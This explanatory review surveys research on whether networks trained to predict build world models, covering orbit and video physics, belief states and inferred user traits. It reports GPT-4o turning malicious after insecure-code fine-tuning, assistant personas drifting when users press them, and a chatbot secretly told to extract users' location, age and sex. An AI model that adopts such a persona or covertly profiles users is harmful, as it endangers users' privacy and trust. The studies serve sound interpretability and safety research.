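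Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with the coordinates themselves. Small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the input positions during training, so the network learned to handle slightly wrong positions. With the right amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits better than token-based ones at every amount of data tested.

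Whether the network represented force accurately depended on how many past positions it could use. Better predictions alone were not enough. The table shows approximate $R^2$ values for linear probes.

| Positions visible | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Networks given a long history of positions seem to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. They also predicted more accurately than networks given only two positions, so training for accurate prediction doesn't by itself favour Newton's method.

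The force result is weaker than it looks. Rearranging the earlier formula for the next position gives

$$-\frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\lVert\vec r_t\rVert^3}\approx\frac{\vec r_{t+1}-2\vec r_t+\vec r_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

The left side is the force per unit of the planet's mass, and the right side is a weighted sum of three successive positions. If a network still represents its two input positions and has computed the next one, a linear probe can approximately recover the force, however the network computed that position. Every star in these simulations had the same mass, so the networks never had to infer it. The probes don't show whether a network would use the forces to learn a new task.

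Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the tokens and the long history but trained their network to predict each planet's movement relative to its star. They also trained it to predict how its own activations for a planet would change, given how far the planet moved. They then fine-tuned it on 25 true forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

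Averaged over eight planets and two time intervals, the cosine rose from 0.337 for an ordinary network to 0.544. With the star's mass doubled and no further fine-tuning, the increase was from 0.271 to 0.413. This is progress, but a cosine of 0.544 is equivalent to a constant error of 57 degrees, and the result comes from a single training run. When predicting orbits under normal conditions, the network with the best forces had more than twice the position error of a different design, which includes a component that compares the positions and movements of pairs of bodies.

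### Nearest cases in simple videos

A network that learns from video has to find the objects in the image as well as predict their motion. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, simplified this task by simulating flat scenes of coloured shapes in which a ball moves at constant speed, two balls collide, or a ball falls along a parabola. They trained video generators from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million clips of each kind. Each generator received the first three frames of a clip and produced the rest, and the team measured the balls' speeds in the generated frames.

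For balls moving at constant speed, the 310-million-parameter generator trained on 3 million clips had an average speed error of 0.012, close to the measuring method's own error of 0.010. When the balls' speeds or sizes were outside the training range, the error was 0.427. More data and larger networks did not reduce errors outside the range.

The models did better with new combinations of familiar objects. The team used eight kinds of object, four in each clip, and left 10 of the 70 possible combinations out of training. As the training data grew from 600,000 to 6 million clips, the share of generated videos of these missing combinations that were physically implausible fell from 67% to 10%.

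Kang and colleagues argue that the generators imitate the most similar training clip instead of applying a law. In one test, a generator trained on clips of fast balls moving left or right was given the start of a clip with a slow ball, and it could make the ball turn around after the first few frames. In another, a generator trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball. The team compared pairs of properties and found that colour had the most influence on what the generator imitated, followed by size, velocity and shape.

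The large errors outside the training range are not very surprising, since these generators had seen only a few kinds of clip. The ball that turns around is stronger evidence against a learned law, because no ball in that test's training clips changed direction.

### Real events on camera

Commercial video generators learn from far more varied footage. To test them, Motamed, Culp and colleagues created the Physics-IQ benchmark in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). They filmed 66 events, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They recorded each one twice from each of three angles, for a total of 396 videos.

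Each generator received either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of those three seconds, and had to produce the next five seconds. Most generators also received a written description of the opening that didn't reveal the outcome. Leaving out the outcome matters because, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, an apple in a generated video may fall only because the prompt described it falling.

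The score combines four comparisons with the real video: where things move, whether they move there at the right time, how much they move, and how much the pixels differ. A score of 100 means the generated video is as close to the real one as a second recording of the same event would be. To measure realism, the team also asked a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to pick out the generated video from each pair.

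| Generator | Physics-IQ score | Gemini spotted the generated video |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet (several frames) | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere (several frames) | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| Sora | 10.0 | 55.6% |

Sora's videos were the hardest to tell from real ones, yet it had the lowest score of the eight generators. This was partly because it often cut to another camera angle despite instructions not to, and Motamed and colleagues expect its score would improve substantially without the cuts. They found no significant correlation between realism and score, but eight generators are too few to rule one out. Individual failures are more informative. In one Runway video, someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water, and a candle appears from nowhere and catches fire.

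These generators date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may score much higher. The 2026 survey *World Models* still concludes that generators reproduce regularities, such as objects usually falling downwards, without enforcing the laws behind them.

### Pixels, features and impossible events

A video generator has to produce complete images, including details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. Suppose a pixel turns black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best prediction is mid-grey (0.5), which gives a squared error of 0.25 however much the network knows about physics. Zhu contrasts models that predict observations with models that predict a more abstract representation of them. The more abstract representation can leave out the random pixel.

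V-JEPA is a video model of this kind. An encoder turns video into a list of features, and a predictor estimates the features of the parts hidden from it. Prediction would be trivial if the encoder gave every input the same features. To prevent this, the target features come from a second encoder. Its weights are a slowly updated average of the first encoder's weights and are not trained directly on the prediction error.

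Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA with a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. The researchers showed the model pairs of videos that differed in a single event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and reappears in only one of the videos. If a model has learned that objects continue to exist, its prediction error should be higher for the video in which the ball does not reappear. The researchers used the encoder and predictor without further training, and V-JEPA had not trained on data from any of the benchmarks. They conclude that an understanding of intuitive physics can emerge from ordinary video, although *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) questions whether video is enough.

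A model passes this kind of test if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video than for the possible one. It doesn't have to predict how fast the ball will be moving when it reappears. V-JEPA could therefore predict that objects persist and still make the kind of errors that Kang and colleagues found in video generators.

Predicting features doesn't guarantee stable motion either. Christou and colleagues trained a small network of the V-JEPA 2 type from scratch on images of a swinging pendulum, with the true angles and velocities as extra labels. From two images, it had to predict the next 20 seconds. Its typical error was 0.88 radians, or about 50 degrees, and the predicted swing lost its regular pattern. They then took the network's estimates of angle and velocity from the two images and advanced them with separately trained equations of motion, which reduced the error to 0.22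 radians. The network's feature predictions were the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from the added equations.

There is less evidence about which physical quantities vision models encode. In *NewtPhys* (2026), researchers used the features of several vision models to predict the force at each pixel of a video. The training videos all had Earth's gravity, 9.81 m/s², and some test videos had values between 0.98 and 20 m/s². Models with better visual features generally did better, as did models that were good at estimating motion, but even the best results were far from useful in practice.

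## Models of the user and the author

A text depends on its writer as well as its subject. A physicist and a six-year-old who watch the same ball fall will describe it differently. A network that predicts text can therefore lower its loss by inferring the writer's knowledge, aims and traits, much as a chess network can predict moves better by inferring a player's skill.

### The argument that language models model agents

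Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues from this that language models learn something about the people behind their training text. The argument has five steps:

1. People write for reasons. A writer has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, which lead to an intention $I$ to communicate something, which leads to an utterance $U$.
2. The training text contains only the utterances. Different writers contradict each other, but a single document is mostly consistent because one person wrote it in one state of mind.
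3. The start of a document is therefore evidence about its writer, and a model that uses this evidence predicts the rest better.
4. Networks learn hidden variables that help with prediction, as they do with grammar, so they should come to represent $B$, $D$ and $I$ approximately, both for the writer and for people the text mentions.
5. These representations then shape the text that the model generates, as a writer's intentions shape what the writer says.

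Suppose a document begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes rutabagas are sentient, so to continue the sentence plausibly, a model has to predict what else someone who does would believe.

Andreas tried the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions its author believes, and nothing in it identifies the author's type. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 such articles.

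If A and B are equally large and don't overlap, an A-author writes any given proposition from A twice as often as an author who believes everything. After $k$ propositions, all from A, the probability that an A-author wrote them is

$$P(\text{A-author})=\frac{1}{1+2^{-k}}$$

The probability that the author draws only on propositions from A is 67% after one proposition from A and 97% after five. The chance that the next proposition also comes from A rises from 50% at the start of the article to 83% after one and 98% after five, so inferring the author clearly helps predict the next proposition.

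A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. Under the assumptions above, and if each token is one proposition, even an ideal reader would score only about 98%, because an author who believes everything occasionally starts with five propositions from the same set. The network seems to have kept nearly all the available evidence. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-articles, 89% of its output was A-type.

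The fourth step is the weakest for real text. Andreas notes that systems that learn hidden variables without labels often learn the wrong ones. He also quotes a GPT-3 passage that no author with consistent beliefs would write, about someone who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, although she always made it for them as a child.

His evidence about desires comes from TruthfulQA, questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. This is evidence only about behaviour, since the prompts may have triggered a careful or careless style of writing without any representation of what the writer wanted.

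In Andreas's view, it makes little sense to ask what a language model as a whole believes, because the beliefs belong to whichever writer it is modelling at the time.

### Author, user and assistant

In a conversation with a chatbot, a model might represent the author of a passage, the user who wants help, and the assistant character whose replies it produces. If a novelist writes a chat log in which a child asks a tutor about fractions, the author is an adult, the user is a child, and the assistant is the tutor. The apparent user may be a researcher running a test.

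Being good at playing the assistant doesn't make a model good at predicting users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained models to write the user's side of conversations. Those built from base models, which are trained only to predict text, did better overall than those built from instruction-trained models. Instruction-trained models without this training were especially poor at predicting how real people open a conversation.

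### Reading and changing a user model

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a user model inside Llama-2-Chat 13B. Real conversations with labelled users were hard to find, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations with users of a given age group, gender, education level or socioeconomic status.

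They trained two kinds of linear probe. For the reading probes, they appended an unfinished chatbot reply, such as "I think the age of this user is", and took the activation at its last token. The added text could prompt an inference the model wouldn't otherwise make, just as CodeLlama seemed to work out a box's contents only when asked about them. For the control probes, they took the activation at the end of the user's last message, just before the model answers.

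To test whether the model uses these traits, Chen and colleagues added a probe's direction to the activations in layers 20 to 29 while the model answered questions such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, with 30 questions for each trait. GPT-4 then had to match two answers to the opposite settings that produced them, for example "adolescent" and "older adult", with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

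In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) later checked how much of the probes' accuracy the text alone could explain. He trained a classifier on counts of short word and letter sequences in the same conversations, without using a language model's activations.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reading probe | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Accuracy, control probe | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
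| Accuracy, text counts alone | 98% | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| Successful edits, reading probe | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Successful edits, control probe | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The text counts did about as well as the probes, so the probes' accuracy is not evidence that Llama-2-Chat infers anything about users beyond what their words reveal. This isn't surprising, since the models that wrote the conversations were told to make the user's trait show. When Garg trained his classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. Part of the signal therefore probably came from the style of the model that wrote the messages rather than from the imaginary user's trait.

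Chen and colleagues point out that their probes generally did better in deeper layers, which suggests that the probes weren't simply picking up on the raw text. But attention may need several layers to gather the relevant words at one position, so probes that detected only a collection of words could also do better in deeper layers.

The edits are better evidence, because counting words in the conversation can't explain why changing an activation changes the answer. The control probes steered the model better than the reading probes despite being slightly less accurate, so the best place to read a trait is evidently not always the best place to change it. For socioeconomic status, the difference in steering was one question out of 30.

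Some of the changes were strange. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after an edit towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights. A user's income might affect which flight to recommend, but it doesn't change which flights exist. Either the edit changed more than the model's picture of the user, or that picture affects what the model states as fact.

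### Showing people the model's picture of them

Chen and colleagues built these probes into a chat interface called TalkTuner. A panel beside the conversation shows the model's current estimate of each trait and its confidence as a percentage. Each estimate starts as "unknown". Users can also fix a trait at a chosen value and have the model answer again.

Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, asked a chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan while the interface displayed estimates of their age, gender and education. After six turns, these estimates were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

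Nearly half of the participants found biased answers. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low, and got an eight-day trip. Three reported longer or more detailed answers after they set their gender to male. Seven worried about privacy and five found it uncomfortable to see the model's guesses, but participants overall strongly wanted to see them.

One man noticed that the panel showed him as female while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The probe was wrong about his gender but correctly indicated how the model was treating him. Chen and colleagues saw this several times. A probe isn't necessarily faulty if it misclassifies real users, since the model's representation of the user may be wrong.

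### Traits inferred from ordinary writing

The most direct way to find out what a model can infer about a writer is to ask it. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight traits of each user. In one example, a writer mentions getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is common.

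GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the traits, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), and worst on education (67.8%) and income (62.5%). Llama-2's accuracy rose with size, from 51% with 7 billion parameters to 66% with 70 billion, so current models probably do better than these 2023 models did.

The researchers determined the correct answers themselves by reading the profiles, with access to search engines and forum names, and left out traits they were unsure about. The scores therefore measure agreement with careful human readers on traits those readers can infer. Many other traits may not be evident from someone's comments.

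GPT-4 could often infer where a writer lived even after names and places were removed from the text. When a commercial anonymisation tool deleted every location it detected, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. It relied partly on local slang. In a simulation, a GPT-4 chatbot secretly instructed to find out where users lived, their age and their sex was right 59% of the time, although the simulated users had instructions not to reveal these facts.

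These results show what models can infer when asked, but not whether a model makes the same inferences during a task such as helping with a recipe, or whether those inferences would affect its response.

### The character the model plays

Researchers have also looked for the traits of the assistant character. In 2025, a team introduced persona vectors, which are directions in activation space for traits such as sycophancy. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language and takes the difference between two averages:

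$$v=\bar h_{\text{with trait}}-\bar h_{\text{without trait}}$$

The first average comes from answers that show the trait and the second from answers that suppress it. Adding $v$ to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how these vectors help to explain why GPT-4o, after researchers fine-tuned it to write insecure code, also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. A few thousand code examples can't plausibly teach a model whom an evil character would invite to dinner. The model must already have learned about such characters, and the fine-tuning moved it towards one of them. Adding the relevant vector produces the malicious answers, and subtracting it suppresses them.

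Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped characters more systematically by having three models answer questions as 275 characters, from "consultant" to "ghost", and averaging the activations for each. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the characters. The main direction separated characters similar to the usual assistant from fantastical ones. When the researchers ran the same texts through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, they found nearly identical directions.

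They also defined an "Assistant Axis" as the default assistant's average activation minus that of the other characters. Pushing base models towards the assistant end made them more likely to complete "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would. This fits Andreas's argument, because it suggests that much of the assistant comes from kinds of people the model had learned about by predicting text.

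The character isn't very stable. In simulated conversations, models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with code, but drifted away when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. To limit this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum $\tau$ for the position along the axis, whose direction is $v$:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\,0)$$

If $v$ has length one, the position is 3 and the minimum is 5, the method adds $2v$. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. Applying the method to several layers reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a harmful role, without lowering performance on tests of ability.

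The assistant may also vary between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared the assistant's persona vector in other languages with the English one. The cosine similarity was 0.92 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.71 for those with little.

According to Beckmann and Butlin, two other studies from 2026 suggest that even basic judgements depend on the character a model is playing. One found a direction that tracks how much a model favours a task. In the default assistant, it responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email, but in an evil character it responds strongly to phishing. The other found that a direction tracking whether a claim is true also shifts with the character. A probe for a model's "beliefs" may therefore measure what the current character would believe.

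### A stereotype or a belief

A chatbot that suggests dresses after reading "my husband" may only be reacting to a word. Getting better over several turns doesn't rule this out, since a simple word counter also accumulates evidence. Suppose women write "husband" four times as often as men, and men write "beard" eight times as often as women. The word counter starts at even odds and multiplies them for each word:

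| Message | Odds of woman to man, word counter | Odds for a reader who tracks the person |
|---|---|---|
| I need a shirt to match my husband's. | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| It should go with my beard. | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Sorry, my husband typed that bit about the beard. | 1 to 4 | at least 4 to 1 |

Only the third message distinguishes a word counter from a reader who tracks the person. It makes the word counter more confident that the user is a man, while the reader discards the earlier evidence. Either could account for the 78% accuracy after six turns in the TalkTuner study. Garg suggests testing for a user model with conversations in which the wording doesn't give the trait away. Corrections like the one in the third message would be a useful addition.

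Lu and colleagues found a related pattern in the assistant's character. The user's latest message predicted the next reply's position along the Assistant Axis fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77), but it poorly predicted how far that position had moved since the previous reply (0.10). The character seems to depend more on the latest message than on its previous position, although that message also reflects the earlier conversation.

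### A trait that doesn't change the answer

A probe may be able to read a user's age while the model multiplies 17 by 23. Editing the age should leave the answer at 391 because age is irrelevant to the question, so an unchanged answer wouldn't be evidence against a user model. If the answer did change, something would be wrong with the edit or with how the model treats its users.

A good test therefore needs both questions where the trait should matter and questions where it shouldn't. For each trait, Chen and colleagues chose 30 questions whose answers it might affect, and most of the edits succeeded. The claim about flights to Hawaii is a failure on a question where the trait shouldn't matter, since a passenger's income doesn't affect which flights exist. Llama-2-Chat's representation of the user thus affects its answers, but sometimes in ways that a correct belief about the user wouldn't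 justify.

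## Whether next-token prediction requires a world model

Researchers have found some record of the board, the boxes or the user in most of the networks described so far, though the record is often patchy. A popular argument implies that it had to be there. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2023 podcast that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. In full, the argument goes like this:

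1. The tokens depend on a hidden state of the world.
2. The best prediction differs from one state to another.
3. Training brings the network close to the best prediction.
4. The network must therefore distinguish the states.

The first premise requires almost no assumptions. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, point out that every set of token sequences has some hidden process that can generate it, provided that the process may have infinitely many states. But infinitely many processes can generate the same sequences. If we mirror an Othello board along with the names of its squares, the lists of moves stay the same, so no network could learn from them which of the two boards people play on. At most, the argument shows that a network distinguishes between states when the difference affects the tokens.

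The second premise is too strong. In the switch example, the next token is a 50/50 guess in either state until "look" appears. The states only need to lead to different predictions at some point.

### Belief states

The tokens often don't determine the state, so even an ideal predictor can only assign probabilities to the possible states. Suppose a dealer tosses one of two coins. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. After each toss, the dealer has a 10% chance of secretly switching to the other coin. An observer who knows these odds can calculate from the tosses the probability that each coin is in use. These probabilities are the belief state.

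If $\eta$ is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, the belief state after token $x$ is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

The entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the process emits $x$ and moves to state $j$, given that it was in state $i$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. For heads,

$$T^{(H)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.72&0.08\\0.02&0.18\end{pmatrix}$$

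The top left entry is the chance that coin A lands heads and remains the coin in use, $0.8\times0.9$. If both coins are equally likely at the start, seeing one head changes their probabilities to $(0.37,\ 0.13)/0.5=(0.74,\ 0.26)$.

| Tosses so far | Probability that coin A is in play | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| H | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| H, H | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| H, T | 0.43 | 0.46 |
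| T, H | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The last two rows contain the same tosses in a different order, and the more recent toss affects the ideal observer's prediction more. A network that only counted heads would make the same prediction for both rows and have a higher loss than the ideal observer.

With two coins, the belief state and the next-token prediction carry the same information, so probing can't show which of them a network represents. The two differ in an example from Shai and colleagues, where the tokens repeat the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" can be sure that the random bit comes next. After "10", the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The best prediction for the next token is therefore 50:50 in both cases. But the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 75% chance of being 1 in the second.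 A predictor that treated the two histories as the same would predict the next token equally well but would be worse at predicting the one after it.

This is why training on the next token can reward information about the whole future. To predict as well as possible, a recurrent network provably must carry forward everything in the past that bears on the future. A transformer doesn't have to, because it can attend to the earlier tokens again and work out that information when it's needed. Shai and colleagues therefore offer only a hypothesis for transformers.

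### A fractal in the residual stream

"Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream" tests its hypothesis with a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and its distances from the three sides give the probabilities of the three hidden states. Each token moves the point by its own rule, and the points reached by applying the rules in every possible order form a fractal.

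The team trained a small transformer on sequences from this process and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct belief states. The map reproduced the fractal, even for the 80% of inputs held back from the fit. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map put every point at the centre of the triangle. The fractal also became sharper during training as the loss fell.

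In Mess3, as with the coins, the geometry found in the network might reflect only the next-token probabilities. The team therefore also tested a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit indicating whether they differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction as another state. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the true belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The whole geometry appeared only when the team joined the activations of all layers.

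The linear encoding is an experimental finding that the argument from prediction doesn't explain. A transformer built by hand solves the same task perfectly without encoding the belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues made no edits, so their experiment shows that the belief states can be decoded, but not whether the network uses them.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a one-layer transformer computes the belief states. The exact update goes token by token, but attention handles all earlier tokens at once. They found that attention adds a separate correction for each token, roughly

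$$\Pr(S_d)+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d\mid Z_s=z_s)-\Pr(S_d)\big]$$

where $S_d$ is the current state and $z_s$ the token at position $s$. Older tokens get exponentially smaller corrections. For the two coins, three heads in a row would give coin A a "probability" of $0.5+0.24+0.19+0.15$, or about 1.09, while the correct value is 0.86. In the trained network, the activations after attention form a different fractal from the ideal one, and the MLP then turns it into something close to the ideal. So even a network that arrives at belief states may get there by an approximation.

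A general belief state over a large world would not fit into any network, because it needs a probability for every possible arrangement of that world. A board with 64 squares and three possible contents per square has $3^{64}$ arrangements. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers track the parts of a world separately. They combined five independent processes into one stream of tokens, with nothing in the tokens to show that there were five. Representing the processes jointly would take 242 dimensions, but representing them separately would take only 10 in total. The trained network used about 10, even when it had room for all 242.

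When the processes were not fully independent, tracking them separately lost some information. The networks still learned to track them separately first and added dimensions later in training. Transformers seem to favour representing the world as separate parts even when this makes their predictions slightly worse, a preference that optimal prediction does not require.

### Belief states in large language models

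Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, most of them new designs that the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. For some processes, the probes were more accurate than is possible using the correct next-token probabilities alone. When the researchers replaced the belief state over the last ten letters with one from another sequence, the models' predictions moved to match it. Inserting random belief states had no such effect.

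The models' predictions were less impressive. On four example processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a rule that looks only at the last 4 to 11 letters. Probes did surprisingly well even on sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before, so something else must account for part of the high $R^2$. Balcells and colleagues had also deliberately chosen processes that the models could learn to predict.

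*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports another case where information can be decoded from layers that don't use it. For processes whose state changes slowly, probes could read the belief state well in the earliest layers, but even replacing the whole activation there failed to change the output as intended.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. While Gemma 2 2B wrote the text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions arranged in a ring. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next and otherwise changed to a neighbouring one. A new transformer with 110 million parameters then learned to predict this text.

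A probe on the new network recovered the ideal belief about the active direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A probe on a control network, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven with equal probability, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore seems to come from recognising eight styles of text, and only a little from learning how they follow each other. The average activations for the eight directions are better evidence that the network learned the ring. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring, the true one fitted these averages best in the new network, but not in the control.

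*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined natural text with no deliberately planted structure and found only one group of features for which both predictions and edits supported a belief state. The evidence is thus strong for small networks trained on artificial processes but still limited for natural text.

### Theorems about agents

Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady, such as a thermostat. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem, the simplest regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must be a homomorphic image of the system. This means roughly that the regulator behaves like a coarser version of the system. The proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information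 about the system's state.

This is a weak sense of "model". A thermostat that heats below 19 °C and stops above it has two states, and these count as a very coarse model of the room's temperature. The theorem also doesn't prove its slogan, because it leaves out good regulators that are more complicated than necessary, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Li and colleagues add that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

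Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that doesn't assume perfect information. If an agent keeps itself or its surroundings within set limits, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment that the agent updates consistently as new input arrives. However, these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend on what the observer counts as success, so researchers can't use the theorem to predict what they will find inside a network.

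Later theorems ask for more from the agent and conclude more. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced the changes with a range of goals. They assume an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the state completely. It can pursue goals with up to $n$ steps in sequence, and its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine every transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

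$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P=0.5$, goals of 51 steps and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.11. With 201 steps it's at most 0.05.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose pressing a lever opens a door 70% of the time. We ask the agent to pursue either "the door opens at most $k$ times in the next 100 presses" or "it opens more than $k$ times", and its first action shows which it chose. As we raise $k$, a competent agent switches from the second option to the first at about 70, which reveals the probability.

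Richens and colleagues also prove that the probabilities of an action's outcomes can't be recovered from the choices of an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. If one lever opens a door 90% of the time and another 20%, such an agent pulls the first. It would do the same if the first worked only 60% of the time, so its choice doesn't reveal how often either lever works.

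None of this carries over directly to a network that only predicts, because such a network has no goals to choose between and its predictions during training don't affect the tokens that come next. The negative result doesn't apply directly either, because the network outputs probabilities and not just a best choice. The question also differs, since Richens and colleagues give the agent the state and recover the transitions, while Othello-GPT receives the moves and has to infer the state. In their work, the "world model" is only information contained in the agent's choices, and an enormous lookup table could make the same choices.

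*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, which is closer to a language model's situation. The theorem would still apply only to a language model that can reliably achieve goals, for instance after reinforcement learning.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller objected in 2020 that some facts about the world are never recorded in the tokens. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, without seeing anything the messages are about. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It manages small talk, but when the other islander reports an angry bear and asks how to make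 a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say.

Bender and Koller's octopus argument makes two separate claims. The first is about how much the training text covers. The octopus fails with the bear because the earlier messages contained nothing similar, whereas a language model trained on much of the internet has had text about bears and sticks in its training data. The deeper claim is that meaning connects words to something outside language, and that patterns in words can't supply the connection. As the mirrored Othello board illustrates, a network can learn how the squares relate to each other but not which physical square a token names. This counts against "understanding" in Bender and Koller's sense, but it doesn't rule out an internal board that follows the rules.

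Merrill and colleagues proved a related limit in 2021. They considered a learner who can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is the kind of information an `assert` statement gives a reader of a program. If each expression's value is the same in every context, the learner can work out which expressions are equivalent. If values can depend on context, as a variable's value does, no algorithm can do this for some classes of languages. This worst-case result shows that text doesn't guarantee access to meaning in general, but it leaves open whether English or Python is among the impossible cases.

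In 2022, Merrill and other colleagues proved a more positive result, assuming that speakers tell the truth and avoid saying what their listeners can already infer. If one sentence entails another, saying the second after the first is as redundant as saying the second twice, and this affects how often the pair appears. A perfect language model of such speakers would therefore contain enough information to determine which sentences entail which others.

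However, real writers repeat and explain themselves. In 2024, Merrill and a different team tried a similar test on real language models. It detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from what the theory predicted. So the models' probabilities reflect something about meaning, though the proof's assumptions about speakers are wrong.

### When training stops short of the best prediction

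The third premise, that training approaches the best prediction, is the one experiments can test most directly. Training falls short on a simple task that Teoh and colleagues used as a test, which is to find a path in a path-star graph. In this graph, several arms lead out from a central node. The prompt lists the graph's connections and names the centre and the end of one arm, and the network has to write the path between them.

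During training, the network is always given the correct path so far. After the first step, it can predict the next node by looking up which node is connected to the previous one, so it learns to copy connections. Only the first step requires looking ahead, because copying connections doesn't determine which arm to take. With five arms, this shortcut gives a loss of $\ln5\approx1.61$ on the first token and zero on the rest. A lower loss is possible in principle, but it is hard to reach with ordinary next-token training.

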